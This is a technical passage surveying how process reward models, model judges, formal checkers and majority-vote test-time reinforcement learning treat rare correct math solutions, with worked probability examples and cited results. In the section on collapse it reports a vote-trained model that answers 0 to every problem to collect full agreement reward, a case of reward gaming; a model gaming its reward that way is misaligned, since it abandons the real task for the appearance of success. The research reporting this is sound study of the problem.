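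A step grader, or process reward model, estimates whether each step is correct. Having people label each step is expensive, so developers often generate the labels automatically. The usual method, described in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), is to have a model write eight completions from a given step and count the step as correct if at least one reaches the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a grader trained this way only learns how likely the completing model is to reach the right answer from that step.

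This often mislabels valid steps that the model can rarely build on. If the model would finish correctly from such a step 5% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the step gets the label "incorrect". At 1%, this happens 92% of the time. The recipe also drops every step after the first "incorrect" one, so the rest of the valid argument never enters the training data.

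The labels also mark a wrong step as correct when a model recovers from it and still reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic labels agreed with human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model completed the solutions.

### How small errors add up over many steps

A common way to use either grader is step-level beam search. It works like ordinary beam search, but it extends partial solutions by whole steps instead of tokens and ranks them by the grader's score instead of their likelihood. At each step, the search keeps the b best of K candidates, and the model writes K/b continuations of each one kept.

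A simpler search would discard a partial solution as soon as the grader rejects a step. If the grader accepts each valid step with probability a, and its errors are independent, a valid solution with T steps is kept with probability a^T.

| Chance of accepting a valid step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 95.4% | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

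The middle row uses a measured rate. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that one widely used 7-billion-parameter step grader accepted 95.4% of valid steps on a standard test. In the worked example, where a valid route has probability 0.01, a grader with this acceptance rate would lower the chance of finding and keeping a valid 20-step solution in 256 attempts from 92% to 63%. If the grader accepted only 80% of the valid steps in an unfamiliar argument, the chance would be about 3%.

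Real errors are probably not independent, since a grader that misjudges an argument at one step may misjudge it again at the next. The errors would then affect fewer solutions, but those solutions would have little chance of being kept. Beam search is also less strict than this filter, because it removes a low-scoring partial solution only if enough others score higher.

Xie and colleagues report how often step graders accept every step of a fully correct solution. One grader trained on automatic labels did so for 99.0% of correct solutions to grade-school problems but only 43.1% of those to olympiad problems. For a grader whose developers had filtered the labels, the figures were 96.4% and 85.5%. The drop on harder problems may come partly from longer solutions, which give a grader more chances to reject a correct step, and partly from harder steps. But the gap between the two graders shows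 that much of the drop depends on how developers make the labels.

### Guided search against plain sampling

Yu and colleagues compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling, which draws independent solutions. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), and measured coverage, also called pass@k.

With a single finished solution, guided search was well ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search with a step grader led by more than 20 points, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with an outcome grader at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Both models showed the same pattern.

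The losses were larger on harder problems. The table shows the coverage of guided search minus the coverage of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems by difficulty level. For the last row, Yu and colleagues left level 5 problems out of training.

| Problems | Outcome grader, 1 solution | Outcome grader, 32 solutions | Step grader, 1 solution | Step grader, 32 solutions |
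|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison gives guided search an advantage because it counts only finished solutions, although the search generated eight candidates for every step it kept. Guided search still did worse, despite generating far more text.

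To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the outcome grader and kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each candidate several times (16 for MATH) and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, the search had valid candidates at some step and discarded them all. In the rest, the model wrote no valid candidates at some step. The search most often discarded every valid candidate when few were valid, as happens when correct solutions are rare.

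Some of these "valid" candidates may have contained errors that a later step repaired, or reached the answer by luck, so the percentages probably overstate how often the search discarded sound reasoning. The 32 solutions from one search can also share early steps, which lowers coverage even when the grader makes no errors.

Yu and colleagues also replaced the grader's ranking with a random draw that gave higher-scoring candidates better odds. At the highest temperature they tried, the top candidate was only about a tenth more likely to be drawn than the bottom one, assuming scores between 0 and 1. This nearly random draw kept at least one valid candidate more often than the ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on level 5 problems left out of training. That is hard to explain if the ranking was any good. Perhaps the highest-scoring candidates resembled one another, so that a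 single grading error removed every valid path at once.

The experiments didn't vary the size of the grader or its training data, and Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy labels hurt their step grader. The crossover points are therefore weak evidence about current graders. The tradeoff should still apply to any imperfect grader, because repeated sampling never discards an unfinished solution.

### Do judges prefer familiar text?

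Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so familiar text has low perplexity. If judges reward low perplexity, replacing likelihood with a judge's verdict brings back some of the bias against rare solutions.

The idea that model judges favor familiar text comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They sorted pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the models they tested favored the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. For most judges, this preference was about as strong when neither answer was the judge's own, so a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may be a preference for familiar text. The researchers couldn't test this explanation on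 GPT-4, which showed the strongest preference for its own answers, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. The judges were older chat models rating open-ended conversation, where quality is partly a matter of taste.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested how much perplexity explains judges' choices between exam answers in English and in another language. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring it suggests that perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When two answers had equal perplexity, the judge still leaned toward English. Familiarity, as measured by perplexity, therefore has some influence but leaves most of the preference unexplained.

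More capable models may not solve the problem. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal in quality. More capable judges were no less biased toward their own answers, and sometimes more so. The study tested self-preference, so it is only indirect evidence about perplexity.

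Xu, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that deleting the problem statement barely changed the scores learned graders gave to reasoning, while altering numbers or breaking the flow of the solution changed them a lot. They conclude that the graders mostly assess coherence. An unconventional proof can be coherent, so this doesn't show that graders would reject one. None of these four studies gave judges valid proofs that differed only in familiarity.

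Developers sometimes penalize unfamiliar responses on purpose. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of responses that look unlike a grader's training data, because a search through many samples tends to find odd responses that the grader overrates. In one example, a long wrong answer scored higher than 99.8% of all responses before the penalty lowered its score. Because the penalty is based on unfamiliarity rather than error, it would presumably also lower the score of an unfamiliar correct solution.

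A model judge can also identify a rare correct solution. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to an AIME problem and then checked each one repeatedly. Only one solution was correct, while 124 shared the same wrong answer. The correct solution received an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.36 for the most common wrong answer and 0.76 for the highest-scoring wrong answer. This case is close to the worked example, and selecting by likelihood would probably have missed the correct solution. Across 15 AIME problems, the method solved 8, while choosing the most common answer among 200 solutions solved 4.

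Zhao and colleagues found that checking worked better when the model first rewrote a solution in conventional theorem-and-proof form. Rewriting might therefore keep the model from rejecting a valid argument because of its odd wording, though it can't make an unusual strategy familiar.

### Fluent mistakes that graders accept

Graders also accept invalid steps, and many do this more often than they reject valid ones. In the test by Agrawal and colleagues, the step grader that accepted 95.4% of valid steps rejected only 30.7% of invalid ones. At those rates, the simple filter described above would keep 39% of valid 20-step solutions and 28% of solutions with exactly one wrong step, so it would hardly separate them. A stricter grader in the same comparison rejected 73.9% of invalid steps but nearly half of the valid ones.

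Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency partly to the training data. In one large set of human labels, 73.1% of steps were correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions were, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. A grader trained on mostly correct steps learns to accept what looks plausible.

Stronger models also accept bad proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. GPT-5 accepted 7, all with critical errors. Giving it a correct solution or taking a vote over five judgments didn't fix this. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) manually inspected the 20 largest grading disagreements and found that 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors.

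Agrawal and colleagues argue that developers should worry more about wrong acceptances than wrong rejections. They consider a search that draws many solutions and returns one that the grader accepts. If a share p of the solutions is correct and the grader accepts wrong ones with probability α, accuracy can't rise above

p / [p + (1 − p)α],

however many solutions the search draws. In the worked example, α = 0.1 gives a ceiling of 9%. By contrast, they prove that wrong rejections alone merely slow the search down.

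But that second result assumes a grader that never accepts a wrong solution. If a grader makes both errors, rejecting correct solutions with probability β, then p(1 − β) replaces p for accepted correct solutions, and the ceiling becomes p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]. Rejecting half of the valid solutions then lowers the ceiling in the example from 9% to 5%. The theorem also assumes that every correct solution is equally likely to be rejected. If a grader always rejects a particular strategy, drawing more samples won't get that strategy accepted.

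### Valid but unconventional solutions

There is little direct evidence on whether graders reject valid unconventional work. In one of the closest tests, *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini and human teaching assistants graded 30 student submissions to a five-part proof problem in a university course. The model was given the instructor's solution and sometimes gave lower marks to students whose approach differed significantly from that solution. It also penalized skipped steps that the course allowed. On solution quality, the model agreed with graduate assistants 67% of the time, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time. The study doesn't report how many of the disagreements came from an unusual approach.

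Other studies mention similar cases in passing. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of the errors made by the best small judges were wrong acceptances. Their wrong rejections on competition mathematics included correct solutions with uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. A manual check in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) found 10 wrong acceptances and 3 wrong rejections by a proof verifier. The wrong rejections included a valid strategy rejected as not explicit enough. Neither study gives a rejection rate for unconventional solutions.

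Reference solutions may cause part of the problem. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), researchers gave graders a deliberately wrong reference solution. The graders sometimes gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from it, and their average error rose from 0.04–0.12 of the available marks to 0.29–0.60. These graders relied heavily on the reference, but a correct reference that uses a different method from the answer might do less harm.

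A judge can accept a question's false premise in the same way. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. Judges penalized solutions that correctly refuted the statement, and on one algebra problem nearly all the judges gave high marks to a false proof.

Some developers try to prevent this. A grading prompt tested in *QED-Nano* (2026) allows other techniques and treats the reference as one of several sufficient solutions. *RefGrader* (2025) gives the grader a set of reference solutions, which improved its grading. The paper explains that partial credit is hard to assign when the grader can't solve the problem using the student's approach, even if it can solve it another way.

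Large proof-grading benchmarks don't necessarily measure how graders treat an approach that differs from the reference solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* and found that two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human grades. But the researchers made the 48 test proofs by inserting errors into reference solutions, so the benchmark can't measure how graders treat other approaches.

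*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a learned verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A model's correct solutions to hard problems are usually rare, so this is evidence that graders can fail where rare solutions matter most. It doesn't show whether the rejected solutions used unusual strategies. A direct test would compare how often graders reject standard and unconventional valid proofs of the same theorem, with similar length and detail.

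### Checkers that follow fixed rules

A checker that applies logical rules accepts an unusual proof as readily as a standard one, provided that someone has written it out in full formal detail. Lean, the proof checker behind many recent AI-written proofs, tests whether each step follows from its rules. Gupta and Joshi note that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem.

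Fixed rules don't guarantee this neutrality. Many rule-based checkers only compare final answers, and they often reject correct ones written in an unexpected format. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict answer checker with a small model judge on 400 responses. The checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected some correct ones in unusual forms, while the judge gave credit for unfinished work. An answer checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning, though, so it has no bias against an unusual strategy that ends in an answer in the usual form.

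In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) check individual reasoning steps on logic puzzles. They use a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The solver adds the negation of a proposed step to the puzzle's clues. If the clues are consistent but adding the negation makes them contradictory, the step must follow from the clues. During training, the method rewards valid steps that the earlier steps did not already imply. "Novel" here means new information within one solution, not an unusual strategy. The solver accepts valid steps however improbable they are, but the language model itself translates the clues into logic, and a bad translation can make the solver reject a valid step.

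*CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to guide a search. When a partial solution fails, the checker returns a conflict core, a set of decisions that can't all appear in a valid solution. The search goes back to the latest decision in the core and never tries that combination again. If the checker can't determine whether a step is valid, it returns "unknown" and the search may keep the step.

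One of their examples is a puzzle in which the model must make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6. If the model begins with 1 + 3 = 4, it has 4, 4 and 6 left, and an exhaustive check shows that these can't make 24. The search rules out that first move and eventually finds 6 / (1 − 3/4) = 24. A learned grader might well have marked down the fraction 3/4 as an unpromising start.

Song and colleagues prove that the search never prunes a valid solution, and finds one if any exists, under six conditions:

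1. Every conflict core is correct, so no valid solution contains it.
2. The number of choices at each step and the number of steps are finite.
3. The model eventually proposes every legal choice at any point to which the search returns.
4. The checker never rejects the beginning of a valid solution.
5. The final check accepts all valid complete solutions and nothing else.
6. The search doesn't run out of budget.

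Conditions 1, 4 and 5 keep the search from discarding a valid solution, and the others ensure that it reaches one. A learned grader generally can't meet condition 4, and Song and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover conflict cores that come from learned graders.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, CORE solved an average of 84.2% of problems across five benchmarks and used fewer checks than Tree of Thoughts, an established search method that solved 81.8%. But these runs requested only four proposals per decision and had a fixed budget, so they did not meet conditions 3 and 6. If a valid step has a 1% chance of appearing in each proposal, four independent proposals will include it only about 4% of the time. The rest of the time, even a perfect checker can't accept the step because the model hasn't written it.

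## Voting and training on the model's own agreement

Developers who have neither a checker nor a trained grader can compare a model's answers with one another. Majority voting samples several solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer. It ignores each solution's likelihood and wording, so an oddly written solution counts as much as a conventional one. But a correct answer that few solutions reach loses the vote, and a model trained on the winning answers may stop producing it.

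### From a vote to a reward

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard argument for voting. If each solution is independently correct with a probability above 0.5, the chance that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of solutions grows. At a probability of 0.6, a vote among 11 solutions is right about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time. When the mistakes are spread across many different answers, the correct answer can win with far less than half the votes, because it only needs more votes than any single wrong answer.

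The same arithmetic lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other answers. A single random solution is correct 30% of the time, but a vote among 64 is correct only about 3% of the time. The 64 solutions almost always include correct ones, and because voting doesn't change the model, another selection method could still find them.

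Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a training signal. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test problems themselves without using the answers:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. The software treats the most common answer as if it were correct.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise.
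4. GRPO, the algorithm mentioned above, compares rewards within a group of 32 of these solutions and makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. The updated model then starts again.

When the majority is right, this moves probability from mistakes to the correct answer, just as training with a true checker would. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On AMC, another competition benchmark, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote, so training on one problem can evidently improve the votes on others.

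Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish and format answers. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of medium ones, which would be odd if only its mathematical ability were holding it back. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut the average length of those solutions from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

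The method also worked on problems where the vote was usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the majority answer is wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of zero, and the model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) likewise argues that majority-vote rewards track training with a true checker, though it describes when label-free training works as an open question.

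High reward accuracy can hide the errors that matter most for rare solutions. If a wrong answer leads with 17% of the solutions and the correct answer has 5%, 78% of the rewards are right, even though every correct solution gets 0 and every solution with the leading wrong answer gets 1. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) audited a run on MATH-500 and found that reward accuracy was 94.7% at first and 94.2% at the end. Rewards given to wrong answers made up 82% of the remaining errors.

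### What a wrong majority does to the correct answer

Shen and colleagues describe a group of 32 solutions in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 18/32, or 0.56. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each solution in the wrong majority a score of about +0.88 and each of the others about −1.13. The update therefore penalizes each correct solution as much as each of the 4 other wrong ones.

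How far they fall depends on what holds the model back. A common form of reinforcement learning maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward, π is the model being trained, π_ref is a reference model, and the Kullback–Leibler term penalizes moving away from the reference. The strength of the penalty is β. The best possible solution has a simple form,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

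where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At β = 1, a reward of 1 multiplies a trajectory's weight by e, about 2.72, and a reward of 0 leaves it alone.

In the example where the correct answer has probability 0.3 and the wrong majority answer has probability 0.5, Z is 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 = 1.86. The correct answer's probability falls to 0.3/1.86, or 0.16, and the wrong one's rises to 0.73. If developers make the new model the reference and repeat the process, Z becomes 2.26 and the correct answer's probability falls to 0.07. After n rounds, it is 0.3 / (0.5eⁿ + 0.5).

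| Rounds | Wrong majority | Correct answer | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.8% | 21% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 3% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.7% |

A correct answer that was common at first becomes a boundary problem's rare success after three rounds and is practically gone after ten.

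If the reference stays fixed at the original model, the correct answer's probability stops at 0.16 however long training continues. The penalty always measures the distance from the original probabilities, so the optimum doesn't move and the losses don't compound unless the majority answer changes. Z can't exceed e^(1/β), so at β = 1 every trajectory keeps at least 37% of its original probability.

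The protection disappears if β is small. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used no penalty by default. They found that adding one with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse of a vote-trained model by only about 40 steps, which they attribute to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. The formula suggests another reason. At β = 0.005, a reward of 1 multiplies a trajectory's weight by e²⁰⁰, so even the fixed-reference optimum leaves the correct answer with essentially no probability.

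He and colleagues also prove that repeated updates with a moving reference drive the majority answer's probability to 1, provided the majority never changes and every update makes some progress. They tested this by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 solutions per vote. The leading answers began with small leads and only 7% to 15% of the solutions, but had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

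In the theoretical limit, solutions that reach the majority answer keep their relative probabilities. If the majority answer is right and an unusual argument accounts for 1% of the solutions reaching it, that argument still accounts for 1% after training, and it becomes more probable overall because the majority answer does. Majority rewards are therefore more likely to suppress correct answers that lose the vote than unusual ways of reaching the winning answer. Real updates may not preserve these proportions exactly, because the same network produces all the solutions.

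### The correct-answer extinction window

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses correct answers on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked each problem separately while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. They compared each problem's share of correct solutions at the start and end of training, then sorted the problems into six groups by outcome, including those that stayed reliably solved, those the model learned and those on which it degraded.

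Pooled over the three models and two of the benchmarks, 44.5% of problems stayed reliably solved, 21.6% degraded and 0.7% were learned. Stronger models lost much less on MATH-500:

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

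Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the initial majority answer is right. Qwen3-4B already solved 74.4% of the problems reliably, so most votes reinforced correct answers.

The "extinction window" is a period early in training when the correct answer can still win the majority vote. Lin and colleagues studied the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or getting worse at. The correct answer won the vote in about 58% of the early steps and almost never in the final third. They also measured the flip rate, which is how often a problem's majority answer changes from one step to the next. The correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it collapsed. Once Llama got worse at a problem, it rarely recovered.

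Lin and colleagues emphasize that degraded problems outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1, but that ratio leaves out most of the improvement. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 36 points while only 0.4% of the problems counted as learned, so the "learned" category must exclude problems that the model already solved some of the time. The answers that disappeared were also not very rare initially. Lin and colleagues found that the window was most useful for intervention when initial accuracy was between 30% and 70%, and that it barely opened when accuracy was near zero. On a boundary problem like the worked example, the correct answer never wins a vote, so vote training would suppress it from the first step.

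A smaller analysis found both outcomes in one run. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC problems. Training reinforced correct solutions where the initial majority was right, and the model also solved some problems it had not solved before. But it lost correct solutions to other problems, which the paper attributes to repeated rewards for wrong majorities.

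### Correct samples that lose the vote

Shen and colleagues measured how often a model's samples include a correct answer but the majority vote is wrong. They drew 32 solutions per problem from models after vote training and subtracted majority-vote accuracy from pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The gap appeared across the models they inspected and was particularly large for Qwen3-1.7B on AMC 2023. There, the 32 samples included a correct answer on 77.5% of the problems, while a single sample was correct 56.1% of the time.

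They also trained copies of the same models with true answers as rewards. Comparing pass@32 after the two kinds of training shows what the wrong votes cost:

| Model and problems | Trained on votes | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC 2023 | 92.5% | 97.5% |
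| Qwen3-4B, hardest MATH problems | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 67.0% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 95.0% |

In the last case, a single sample from the vote-trained model was correct 49.5% of the time, almost the same as its pass@32. The model had nearly stopped giving alternative answers, so drawing more samples no longer helped. The true-answer models were trained on the answers to the same problems used to score them, which inflates their results, and the table doesn't show pass@32 before training. The table is still good evidence that the harm from wrong votes varies widely, from none to 45 points.

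### Rewards for certainty, and gains followed by collapse

Some methods reward the model's certainty instead of agreement among its answers. One rewards low entropy, which favors solutions with few uncertain tokens. Another rewards self-certainty, the average divergence of the model's token probabilities from a uniform distribution. Others reward a trajectory's probability or its average log-probability per token.

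These rewards act on the trajectory itself, so they can suppress an unusual argument even when it reaches the most common answer. He and colleagues show that rewarding average log-probability leads to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · π(y)^(1/(β|y|)),

where |y| is the number of tokens and π(y) is the model's current probability for the trajectory. If the current model is the reference, this is power sampling with an exponent above 1, and the exponent is larger for shorter solutions. In the earlier example of three correct trajectories at 0.15 each and one wrong one at 0.30, majority voting would reward the correct answer. If the solutions are equally long, a reward for likelihood favors the wrong trajectory.

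He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems, separately with each of five rewards, one based on voting and four on certainty. Training with the vote reward at first matched or beat training with true answers on three competition benchmarks, but accuracy later fell while the vote reward kept rising. All five methods eventually failed, though in different ways. Rewarding probability led to very short answers, and the two entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text. Voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly. Even with the most stable settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

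More votes per problem made training collapse sooner. With 32 solutions per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With 8 or fewer, it lasted the whole first pass. A larger vote identifies the model's current majority answer more reliably, but if that answer is wrong, training pushes the model more consistently toward it.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of such a collapse. After 846 steps of vote training on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the final answer 0 to different problems and earned the full reward because all its solutions agreed. In one response, it correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. Pass@k would count this as a lost solution, although the model still produced the correct reasoning.

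Other experiments also found early gains followed by decline. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had proposed updating the majority labels throughout training, in the hope that better votes would keep improving the model. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority votes became much less accurate during such training in all three models tested. Comparing answers across rephrased versions of each question kept accuracy stable, presumably because a shortcut tied to one wording no longer earned the reward.

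The general collapse did not occur when He and colleagues trained on 32 or 128 problems, but their runs with 512 or more consistently collapsed. They suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally, while training on thousands shifts its behavior everywhere. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains collapse as the combined effect of many problems whose updates push the model in a shared direction. In its experiments, removing that direction from a simplified model prevented collapse, but in a full network the instability moved elsewhere.

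A model's average accuracy can hold steady even as it loses correct answers that only a minority of its samples gave. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems where the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. They also trained on six problems, one at a time, with a certainty-based reward. On each of the six, the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong, but the model's answers to two unseen problems still changed from wrong to right. Training can thus improve a model's performance on other problems while making it more certain of its wrong answers to the problems it practices.

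### Repeated training on accepted solutions

An older form of self-training skips the reinforcement learning. The model writes solutions, a filter accepts some, and developers fine-tune the model on those, then repeat the process. STaR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes, accepts solutions whose final answers are correct. When the model fails a problem, developers can give it the correct answer and prompt it to write reasoning that leads to that answer.

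If a majority vote filters the training data, it excludes every solution with a minority answer. A model that learned to reproduce the remaining data perfectly would then lose correct minority answers in a single round. Zuo and colleagues treat the accuracy of the model's initial votes as the ceiling for traditional self-training, because the filter uses those votes.

Rare solutions can also become rarer when the filter makes no mistakes. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have an 85% chance of producing no correct solution. The problem then contributes nothing to the next round, while an easy problem may contribute 16 solutions.

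Unusual strategies on easier problems face a different risk, because they can disappear by chance. Suppose that 5% of a model's correct solutions to a problem use an unusual argument, and each round trains on 16 accepted solutions. The chance that none of the 16 uses the argument is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. If the model then uses the argument exactly as often as its training data did, the chance that the argument has disappeared rises to about 59% after a second round. On average the argument keeps its share, because chance sometimes makes it more common, but once it reaches zero it can't return. In the long run it disappears 95% of the time.

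Real fine-tuning doesn't copy the data so exactly, and practice on other problems may preserve the argument. Collecting more solutions per problem would also slow the loss. This arithmetic shows how rare solutions could become rarer, but measuring the effect would require tracking strategies over several rounds. In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions the models had generated, after filtering them with the true answers. Average accuracy on five competition benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 53.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 29.7% to 31.7% for a smaller one. That was one pass of training, and average accuracy doesn't measure whether rare solutions became rarer.

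### Protecting correct minorities

Several methods try to keep a wrong majority from taking over. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general case for them by arguing that reducing dozens of solutions to one winning answer discards all the information in the others.

Lin and colleagues use the flip rate as a warning. While a problem's majority answer keeps changing, their method, TTRL-Guard, weakens the reward for that answer and gives a small reward to minority answers with many votes. If a contested problem later settles on one answer, the method skips many of the updates on that problem. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, TTRL-Guard cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%. Accuracy rose less for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (42.3% to 45.5%) and Qwen3-4B (57.6% to 59.7%).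 But a minority answer needs about a quarter of the votes to earn the small reward. A correct answer with a probability of 0.3 would usually get it, but the valid route in the worked example, with a probability of 0.01, would not.

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, give a condition for when a minority can win. (Their method has no connection to CORE, the checker-guided search described earlier.) It scores groups of solutions with the same answer by their size, the similarity of their reasoning and the model's confidence in them. A correct group of n solutions beats a wrong group of m only if

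c_correct > c_wrong · (m − 1)/(n − 1),

where c measures how strongly the solutions within a group support one another. With 8 correct solutions against 24 wrong ones, the correct group needs about 3.3 times as much internal support. Higher confidence in the correct solutions lowers this threshold, but a single correct solution can't win. The method also rewards similar reasoning, so a mistake repeated in nearly the same words may beat a correct answer reached by several different arguments. Over 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, it raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for majority voting.

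Another way to avoid counting votes is to examine the steps within each solution. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, found that the intermediate steps of correct solutions tend to point toward their own final answer early and consistently, while those of wrong solutions shift between answers. Their method rewards this consistency and adds a bonus for less probable steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on competition mathematics, close to the 51.8% it scored when trained with the true answers. A rare solution could earn a high reward under this method, but one that explores a wrong answer before reaching the right one would earn a lower reward.

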